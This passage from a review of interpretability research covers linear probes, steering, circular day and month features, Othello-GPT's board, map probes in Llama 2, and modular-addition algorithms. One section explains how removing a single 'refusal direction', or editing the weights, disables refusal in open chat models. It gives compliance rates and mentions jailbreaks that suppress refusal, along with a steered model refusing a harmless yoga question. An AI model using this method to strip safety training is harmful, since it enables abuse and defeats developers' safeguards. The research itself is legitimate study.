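Linear methods fail to extract some of the information a model has. Evan Hernandez and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear map could turn a model's representation of a country into that of its capital, but the same method failed for companies and their chief executives. Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2025 that such maps tend to work when the two names often appear together in the training data.

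The claim that some features are linear is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can count any counterexample as one of the features that aren't. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and test data when they make a claim about linearity. Researchers should also state whether the model uses the information or only contains it, which a probe alone can't show.

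### A direction that controls refusal

Steering tests whether a model uses a direction. A researcher adds the direction, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it generates text. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues used steering vectors to make models write more positive or less toxic text. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which shifted the model's answers towards the bridge.

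In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to refusal, which developers deliberately train into chat models. They studied 13 open models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and for each of the last few tokens of the prompt, and each difference gave a candidate direction. They then used a separate set of instructions to choose the candidate that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else.

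To remove the chosen direction *r*, scaled to length 1, from an activation vector *x*, they computed

*x′* = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

Removing the refusal direction at every layer and every token stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

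Editing the weights so that no part of the model can write along *r* has the same effect as removing *r* from the activations. The table shows how often several models complied, before and after this edit, with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message.

| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
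|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

With their default system prompt, the edited Llama 2 models still refused most requests, so they can apparently refuse without the direction. The prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues doubt that its wording fully explains the difference.

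An informed reader in early 2024 could have expected some direction to influence refusal, since researchers had already steered several other traits and studied directions for harmlessness. It was harder to foresee that removing one dimension out of thousands would largely disable a behaviour that developers had deliberately trained, and that this would work in all 13 models. The team searched through many candidate directions, but it tested the selected one on new instructions, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

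### More than one refusal direction

One direction is enough to control refusal, but others work too. In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that can each control it. That year Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, summarises both studies and reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

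*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, unclear requests and abilities the model lacks. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

Different directions can have the same effect. Suppose the later layers trigger refusal based on how far the activations point along (1, 0, 0). Adding (0.7, 0.7, 0) raises that value by 0.7, and so does adding (0.7, 0, 0.7), although the two directions are 60° apart. However, if the activations are (1, 0, 0), removing the first of these directions leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0), so half of the refusal signal remains.

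The 2026 results fit this picture. Removing individual directions left other refusal components in place, and researchers using sparse autoencoders found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal and others that shape the style of each kind. The title of the 2024 paper is therefore right about how refusal can be controlled, but it makes the model's representation of refusal sound simpler than it is.

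### Days and months in a circle

If every feature had its own direction, a feature could vary only in its strength along that direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need at least two dimensions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Many two-dimensional patterns don't qualify because they can be split into simpler features. For example, a place's latitude and longitude could be two independent features, and dog breeds could be separate features that never occur together. The team called a feature irreducible if no rotation of the space splits it in either of these ways.

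They looked for such features in sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could describe every point on a circle with two directions, but the sparsity penalty discourages using both at once, so it tends to learn many similar directions spread around the circle instead. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

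The team then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 problems about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day *α* belongs at the point

(cos(2π*α*/7), sin(2π*α*/7))

The team moved the model's position on the circle to that of a different day and set the rest of that token's activations to their average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations did. Two dimensions therefore carried most of the information about the day that the model used. GPT-2 also had the circles but solved only 8 problems about days and 10 about months, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

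Calling these features non-linear is slightly misleading. A circle lies in a flat plane, and two weighted sums, one for the cosine and one for the sine, give the position on it. Engels and colleagues make this point themselves. Their result contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but linear probes can still read the circle. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a more thoroughly non-linear case in recurrent networks that store the positions of tokens in concentric layers.

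Engels and colleagues also saw that "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday, as though the circle tracked time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.

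When Gupta's team steered around the circle in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The team also wrote prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". These prompts mostly moved the representation towards the centre along the line for one of the two days, and rarely into the gap between them.

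These results partly restore support for the linear view. Each day seems to have a direction, and the distance from the centre reflects how strongly the text indicates that day. But the seven directions lie in one plane in calendar order, so they still aren't seven separate features. The result also may not extend to colour or other concepts that vary smoothly, because days take only seven distinct values.

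How a model calculates with days is also less clear than it seemed in 2024. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. This finding may be compatible with the earlier experiment, since the circle could represent the starting day while another mechanism does the addition.

### Circles from word counts

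Months may form a circle in a model simply because of how people write about them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word vectors trained on such statistics arrange the months in a circle.

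Four seasons are enough to show why. Give each season an association of 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. The average is 1.25, and subtracting it leaves 1.75, −0.25 and −1.25. A word-vector method looks for vectors whose products match these numbers, and apart from rounding, the following ones do:

| Season | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
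| Spring | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| Autumn | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

The first two numbers place the seasons around a circle, in order. The third makes a smaller zigzag, which a method limited to two numbers would drop. Twelve months produce more of these smaller waves, and Karkada and colleagues predicted their sizes too. The predictions matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

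The team then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often with December than with August. The proofs cover only word vectors, but transformers also use context. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer.

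*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. The extended theory accounts for a sphere that researchers had found in language models' representations of stars and other celestial objects.

Simple word vectors serve as a null model for these shapes, because they can't work out what day comes two days after Monday, yet this kind of training still arranges the months in a circle. A circle in a transformer is therefore weak evidence that the circle was learned for arithmetic. The case that the model uses it for arithmetic depends on interventions like those of Engels's team.

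### Which claims held up

By the time researchers trained probes on large language models, they had good reason to expect linear probes to detect many properties. They had seen a weaker form of this linear structure in word vectors since 2013, and the design of transformers made it likely. They had less reason to expect the probes to work so well in the middle layers, because theory doesn't explain why they would.

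Arditi's team showed that one direction could switch refusal, a complex and deliberately trained behaviour, on and off in every model they tried. This degree of control was a new finding, since a successful probe doesn't imply that steering will work, and the word-vector experiments never tested whether a model used the offsets. Later work has found more directions involved in refusal but hasn't overturned that result.

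The claim that all features are one-dimensional, the boldest of the three, turned out to be false. There were signs of this before 2024. Small networks trained on clock-like arithmetic had learned circles by 2022, and Bricken and colleagues speculated in 2023 about features that form curved surfaces. The result did little to undermine the methods built on the hypothesis, since a linear probe can read a circle and Engels's team used sparse autoencoders to find the circles for days and months. It matters more for anyone who treats each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary as a separate concept, because several entries may describe parts of the same circle.

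## Maps and game boards inside language models

Two other well-known findings are a representation of a game board inside a model trained on lists of moves and a map of the world inside Llama 2. Like the circle of months, both might reflect only the statistics of the training data. Researchers often cite them as evidence that language models build *world models*, internal representations of whatever their text describes. The opposing view is that the models learn only surface statistics, a long list of correlations between words.

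### A board nobody described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied the game Othello, where the "world" is a board whose state is easy to check. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can flip discs several squares away.

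The team wrote each game as a list of the squares played and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next one. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, the team trained another model on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. That model's error rate was 0.02%.

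The researchers then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and non-linear ones, which had an extra layer of neurons. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
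| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Probes on the untrained network did better than guessing because random layers preserve some information about the moves, and a square is occupied if someone has played there. But the non-linear probe did hardly better than the linear one on that network. It could not recover the colours of the pieces from the preserved information, so its 1.7% error rate on the trained network depends on something the model learned.

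To test whether the model used this board, the team changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, say, from a white disc to a black one. They repeated this in each later layer, because information from before the edit would otherwise have carried forward. Then they compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned what to play on those boards by remembering similar games.

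In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess transcripts and found that it predicted legal moves so well that it appeared to track the board. That result gave reason to expect that a probe would find at least part of the Othello board. The success of the edits was less predictable, especially on impossible boards.

### Mine and yours

Because linear probes did poorly, Li's team concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. This was a problem for the linear hypothesis, because the model seemed to be using a feature that didn't correspond to any direction.

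Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Accuracy rose from about 75% with black and white labels to 99.6%.

A small calculation shows why the first labels failed. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign. Now suppose a linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c*:

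black discs: *a* + *b* + *c* or −*a* − *b* + *c*

white discs: *a* − *b* + *c* or −*a* + *b* + *c*

Both pairs average to *c*, so no choice of weights can make the sum high for every black disc and low for every white one. A probe with an extra layer can combine *m* and *t*, and Nanda suggests in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Li's non-linear probe did this. If about 53% of squares are empty, a probe that recognises all of those and guesses the colour of the rest will be right about 76% of the time, which would explain the 75%.

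The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's owner and left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier, more elaborate method (0.12). Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

This result counts as a successful prediction because the linear hypothesis could have failed. The hypothesis implied that Li's probe was computing the colours from simpler features, each with its own direction. Researchers might have found no such features, or found directions that predicted the board but had no effect on the model's moves. Specialists disagreed beforehand about the outcome. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had recorded a prediction that the underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had thought it was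 truly non-linear. Nanda leaned towards a linear code but saw the successful edits as moderate evidence against it.

The test was still somewhat easy to pass, because the hypothesis didn't specify which features would be linear. If "mine" and "yours" had failed, its supporters could have kept trying other labels. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an example from physics, in which a network that stores the square of a distance could be said to represent distance non-linearly or distance squared linearly. In Othello, though, one simple relabelling worked for the whole board, and the edits confirmed it. The relabelling also makes sense in hindsight, because swapping all the colours and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged.

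Others have found similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a linear representation of the board that, at certain layers, influenced the model's next move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one network design. But all these models were trained on Othello moves, so the results don't show that a model trained on ordinary text will represent the situations it reads about as accurately.

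### Rules or local checks

Othello-GPT doesn't always work out the whole board before it finds legal moves, although a programmer would probably write code that does. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the model's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves often came first. The board is fuller by then and a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler checks may be enough. But the model still used its internal board late in the game, since editing it at that stage reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

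In 2024 a group in a training programme run by Nanda studied how the model calculates the state of the board, and found evidence that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small area. Under one rule, roughly, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model treats B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The group also found neurons that respond to arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of the 1,036 arrangements almost perfectly. The group's best guess was that the model relied on a collection of such heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also used a compact algorithm.

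The design of a transformer makes local rules likely. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to work out the current board by replaying a game of up to 60 moves one at a time. It also can't start from the finished board for the previous move, because that board becomes available only in a late layer, and earlier layers can't use it.

The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board position and uses it to choose moves. The later work shows that it works out the position through a patchwork of checks rather than by replaying the game by the rules. These findings are compatible, since even an ordinary Othello program looks like a long series of local checks to someone who watches the processor and can't see the source code. The difference matters in practice because a patchwork may fail on rare positions that a short set of rules would handle.

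### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Li's probe identified the board correctly but was misleading about how the model stored it, because the probe had probably done part of the calculation itself. Researchers had worried for years that powerful probes might do this, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the problem.

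They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set. If "cat" received label 7, it had label 7 in every sentence. ELMo had no reason to learn these arbitrary labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

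selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the second probe could learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, its accuracy on parts of speech was weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed that accuracy.

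Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have seemed better only because it made individual words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control label never changes. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which makes that task quite unlike the real one. The objection limits what selectivity can show, but researchers can choose control labels that fit their problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes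 on a model's step-by-step reasoning. The position of a step partly predicts the outcome the probes are meant to detect, so one control shuffles the labels only among steps at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

A map probe might learn the geography from the coordinates researchers supply rather than from the model. This is a bigger risk than memorising words, which researchers can check for by testing the probe on places it wasn't trained on. Controls of this kind cannot show that a model uses the information. To show that, researchers need to intervene on the model, as they did with the Othello board.

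### A map in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for maps and timelines in models trained on ordinary text. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world and made similar lists for the United States and New York City. For time, they used the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of *New York Times* headlines.

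They ran each name through Llama 2, recorded the residual stream at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. The probe's weights *W* minimised

|*Y* − *AW*|² + λ|*W*|²

Here *A* contains the activations and *Y* the true coordinates or dates. The second term keeps the weights small, which discourages memorisation. The team scored the probes on names they had not been trained on, using

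*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for historical figures. For New York City, where many of the places are obscure, it reached only 0.36. Larger models did better, and non-linear probes added little.

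Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could get such scores even if the model had no map. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country. A latitude probe could weight each direction by that country's average latitude and add up the results, which would put every French town at France's average latitude. The model would represent only which country each town is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are.

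Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model itself had learned spatial features by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features. The model could also have features for larger regions, which would help the probe place a country it had never seen.

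### The same facts from word counts

Researchers had already recovered maps from text with much simpler methods. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similarly newspapers wrote about the 50 largest US cities. They used latent semantic analysis, the method based on compressed word counts that had done poorly on analogies. When they placed cities with similar contexts close together, the positions correlated with real longitude and latitude. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* also encodes the geography of Middle-earth.

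The 2009 method built its map without coordinates, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probes were trained on thousands of them. But, as *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out, the 2009 map gave only relative positions and could not distinguish north from south. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this research covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test word vectors on their own much larger dataset.

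*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did so with the same names, the same kind of probe and the same training and test split. The simplest baseline averaged the fixed vectors of the words in a name. It could not distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tried vectors trained separately for each Wikipedia article. The table gives median errors for both kinds of vector and for two language models, on places and people that have an article vector.

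| Representation | *R*², latitude / longitude | Error for places | *R*², year of death | Error for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

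Much of the map can come from vocabulary. Barenholtz found that the vectors of eastern place names were closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones were closer to those of words such as "UCLA" and "Anaheim". A probe can estimate longitude by combining thousands of such associations.

Theory also predicts that a linear probe will succeed. Karkada and colleagues, who explained the circle of months, extended their argument to places and historical years. If the distance between two places mainly determines how often they appear together, word vectors contain smooth waves across the map. The probe can estimate a place's rough position from a weighted sum of the longest waves, and adding shorter waves makes the estimate more precise.

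Someone familiar with this history should therefore have expected Llama 2 to contain a rough world map and, for much the same reasons, a rough timeline. The results for historical figures are even less surprising than those for places, since the article vectors nearly match the 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, because Barenholtz specified which place an ambiguous name like Paris referred to, while Llama had to infer it from the name. The article vectors also came from Wikipedia, the main source of the place names.

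*R*² is a poor measure of how detailed a map is. Predicting each place's position as the average position of the places in its country gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This beats every model in the table, although the predictions don't distinguish between places within a country. The article vectors and Pythia also have similar *R*² values, even though Pythia's median error is about half as large. Because *R*² is based on squared errors, a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements.

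### What word counts leave unexplained

Locations predicted from Llama 2's activations are far more precise than the baseline's, and some of this precision goes beyond identifying the right country. Within countries, the ordinary probe's predictions correlated at 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for averaged word vectors. Barenholtz then removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear method could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. Its within-country correlations were higher, at 0.55 and 0.53. The model apparently contains more local geography than an ordinary probe picks up, perhaps because such a probe can reduce its error most by getting the country right. Also removing what the activations shared with averaged word vectors lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

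This is the best evidence in the comparison that Llama's map is more than a set of country labels. It doesn't show whether the extra detail comes from a different kind of representation or from richer word associations. A map learned from word associations could still be a map, since a model trained only on text has nothing else to learn from. But the coordinates don't seem to form a system that a probe can easily extend. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, the probe's predictions for places there were less accurate than guessing those places' average location every time. This was true for every representation, including Llama's.

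Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that tracked place or time. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they fixed one time neuron at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book came out. This changed the decade the model predicted, so the neuron influenced its answers, which a comparison with word vectors can't account for. But three examples are much weaker evidence than the 2,000 board edits in Li's study, and changing a date is a simpler effect than changing which moves are legal.

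A comparable test for the map would be to change a city's position inside the model, then ask the model about the city's neighbours, its climate and the direction to other cities. If the answers all changed to fit the new location, the map would play a role like the Othello board's. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, but do not show, that the representations of space and time they found belong to a larger world model that Llama uses in this way.

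## Algorithms recovered from trained networks

Othello-GPT represents the board accurately, but it seems to work out the position from many separate local checks. Some researchers expect networks in general to be a tangle of overlapping tricks that nobody can follow, because training rewards only low error. Others expect training to tend to find compact algorithms that a person could write down, because a short general rule often handles new cases better than many special cases do. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Neel Nanda described these views as two ends of a spectrum and argued that findings such as induction heads rule out the incomprehensible end.

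### Addition in waves

The best evidence for compact algorithms comes from small networks that do a single task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

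The network soon memorised its training pairs but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers first reported this kind of delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022.

From the weights, Nanda's team worked out how the trained network adds. It first turns each number into waves. For a few frequencies *k*, it represents *a* by cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113), which together give a position on a circle. It does the same for *b*. The next layers combine the two sets of waves, using identities such as

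cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is a weighted sum over the frequencies:

score(*c*) = Σₖ *α*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then a multiple of 113.

Suppose *a* is 50 and *b* is 80. The sum is 130, so the answer is 17. At frequency 14, the answer 17 scores cos(2π × 14 × 113/113), which is 1 because the angle is 14 full turns. The answer 18 scores 0.71, but 25 scores cos(2π × 14 × 105/113), or 0.998, because 14 × 105 is almost a multiple of 113. The scores for 17 and 25 are hardly different at this one frequency, and the network used five. The table gives the scores from all five, weighted equally.

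| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

This formula passed stricter tests than all but a few explanations in interpretability. With fitted weights, it accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's made the predictions slightly better. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

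Using this explanation, the team measured how well copies of the network saved during training did with only the five frequencies. They found that the wave algorithm had been building up gradually since about pass 1,400, long before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

A specialist could have guessed part of this. Waves are a standard mathematical tool for modular arithmetic, and researchers had already seen circles in the way such networks represent numbers. The setting also favoured a compact solution, because the networks grokked only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or some other form of regularisation. Still, Nanda's team called the periodic patterns surprising, and nobody had previously shown a trained network using the whole algorithm.

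### The clock and the pizza

The universality hypothesis is that different networks converge on the same solution, which would mean that an explanation of one carries over to others. Within months of the modular addition result, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) seemed to provide a counterexample on the same task, this time with 59 numbers.

Zhong's team compared ordinary transformers with transformers whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. The ordinary ones appeared to use the algorithm that Nanda's team had found, which Zhong's team named the Clock because it adds angles. The fixed-attention ones used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle.

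An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, which is half of their sum, 8. The numbers 10 and 10 also add up to 8 on a clock, and their midpoint is at 10, directly opposite 4. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its midpoint on the line through 4 and 10, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

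The weakness leaves a mark on the scores, which for a single frequency and *p* numbers are

score(*c*) = |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The first factor shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. In one network with fixed attention, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Using several circles compensated for the shrinking factor, raising the network's accuracy from 33% with one circle to 91% with three.

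Zhong's team then blended the two designs in varying proportions and saw a fairly sharp switch between the algorithms. Their results also suggest that networks don't all learn a single solution. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had representations that met the team's strict definition of a circle, and the share was 6–12% among networks with two to four layers. The team found lines and more complicated curves in other networks and left most of them unexplained.

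Two later papers defend universality. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the frequencies together single out one. In the table, frequency 14 leaves 17 and 25 nearly tied, and frequency 35 rules out 25.

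Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined all the neurons of one frequency together. They found that a Clock network published by Zhong's team contained the Pizza's filled disc rather than a bare circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks of both designs gave similar results. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A third design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, learned a doughnut shape. They count this as part of the same family because flattening the doughnut in a certain way gives the disc.

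Whether networks converge on the same algorithm therefore depends on how abstractly one describes it. They do if the algorithm is described as combining several waves that each narrow the answer. But a description broad enough to cover both discs and doughnuts gives less detail about what any one network does. The findings about the waves and the final scoring have held up since the first study, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports both in recurrent networks too. Later researchers have revised the account of how the waves of *a* and *b* combine in the middle.

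In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained to combine reorderings of a list and proposed an algorithm that generalised the one for modular addition. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues later found a different algorithm in networks trained under identical conditions. So even in tiny networks, an elegant algorithm that fits the evidence may not be the one the network uses.

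Looser similarities between networks are common. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites studies that found similar representations across random starts, network sizes and designs, and suggests that this similarity may mainly reflect the structure of the data. Networks can share representations for that reason and still compute with them differently.

### After "A B … A", predict "B"

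Language models contain a simple algorithm of their own. When a text has contained A followed by B and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Having read "Mrs Dursley", for example, the model expects "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. The first head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the token after it. The entry for "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
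2. When "Mrs" appears again, the second head, which is the induction head, searches for a token that "Mrs" came before. It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" into the current token's residual stream, which raises that word's score as the next word.

The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens that never occurred together in training, so the model hasn't just memorised a list of word pairs. A one-layer transformer normally can't carry out the rule, because the second head needs the first head's output.

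Anthropic researchers had found induction heads in two-layer models in 2021. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

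Across 34 models, this difference rose suddenly, from below 0.15 early in training to about 0.4 after a short window. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither the sudden rise nor induction heads. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model that had passed through the window was better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", as the rule would predict.

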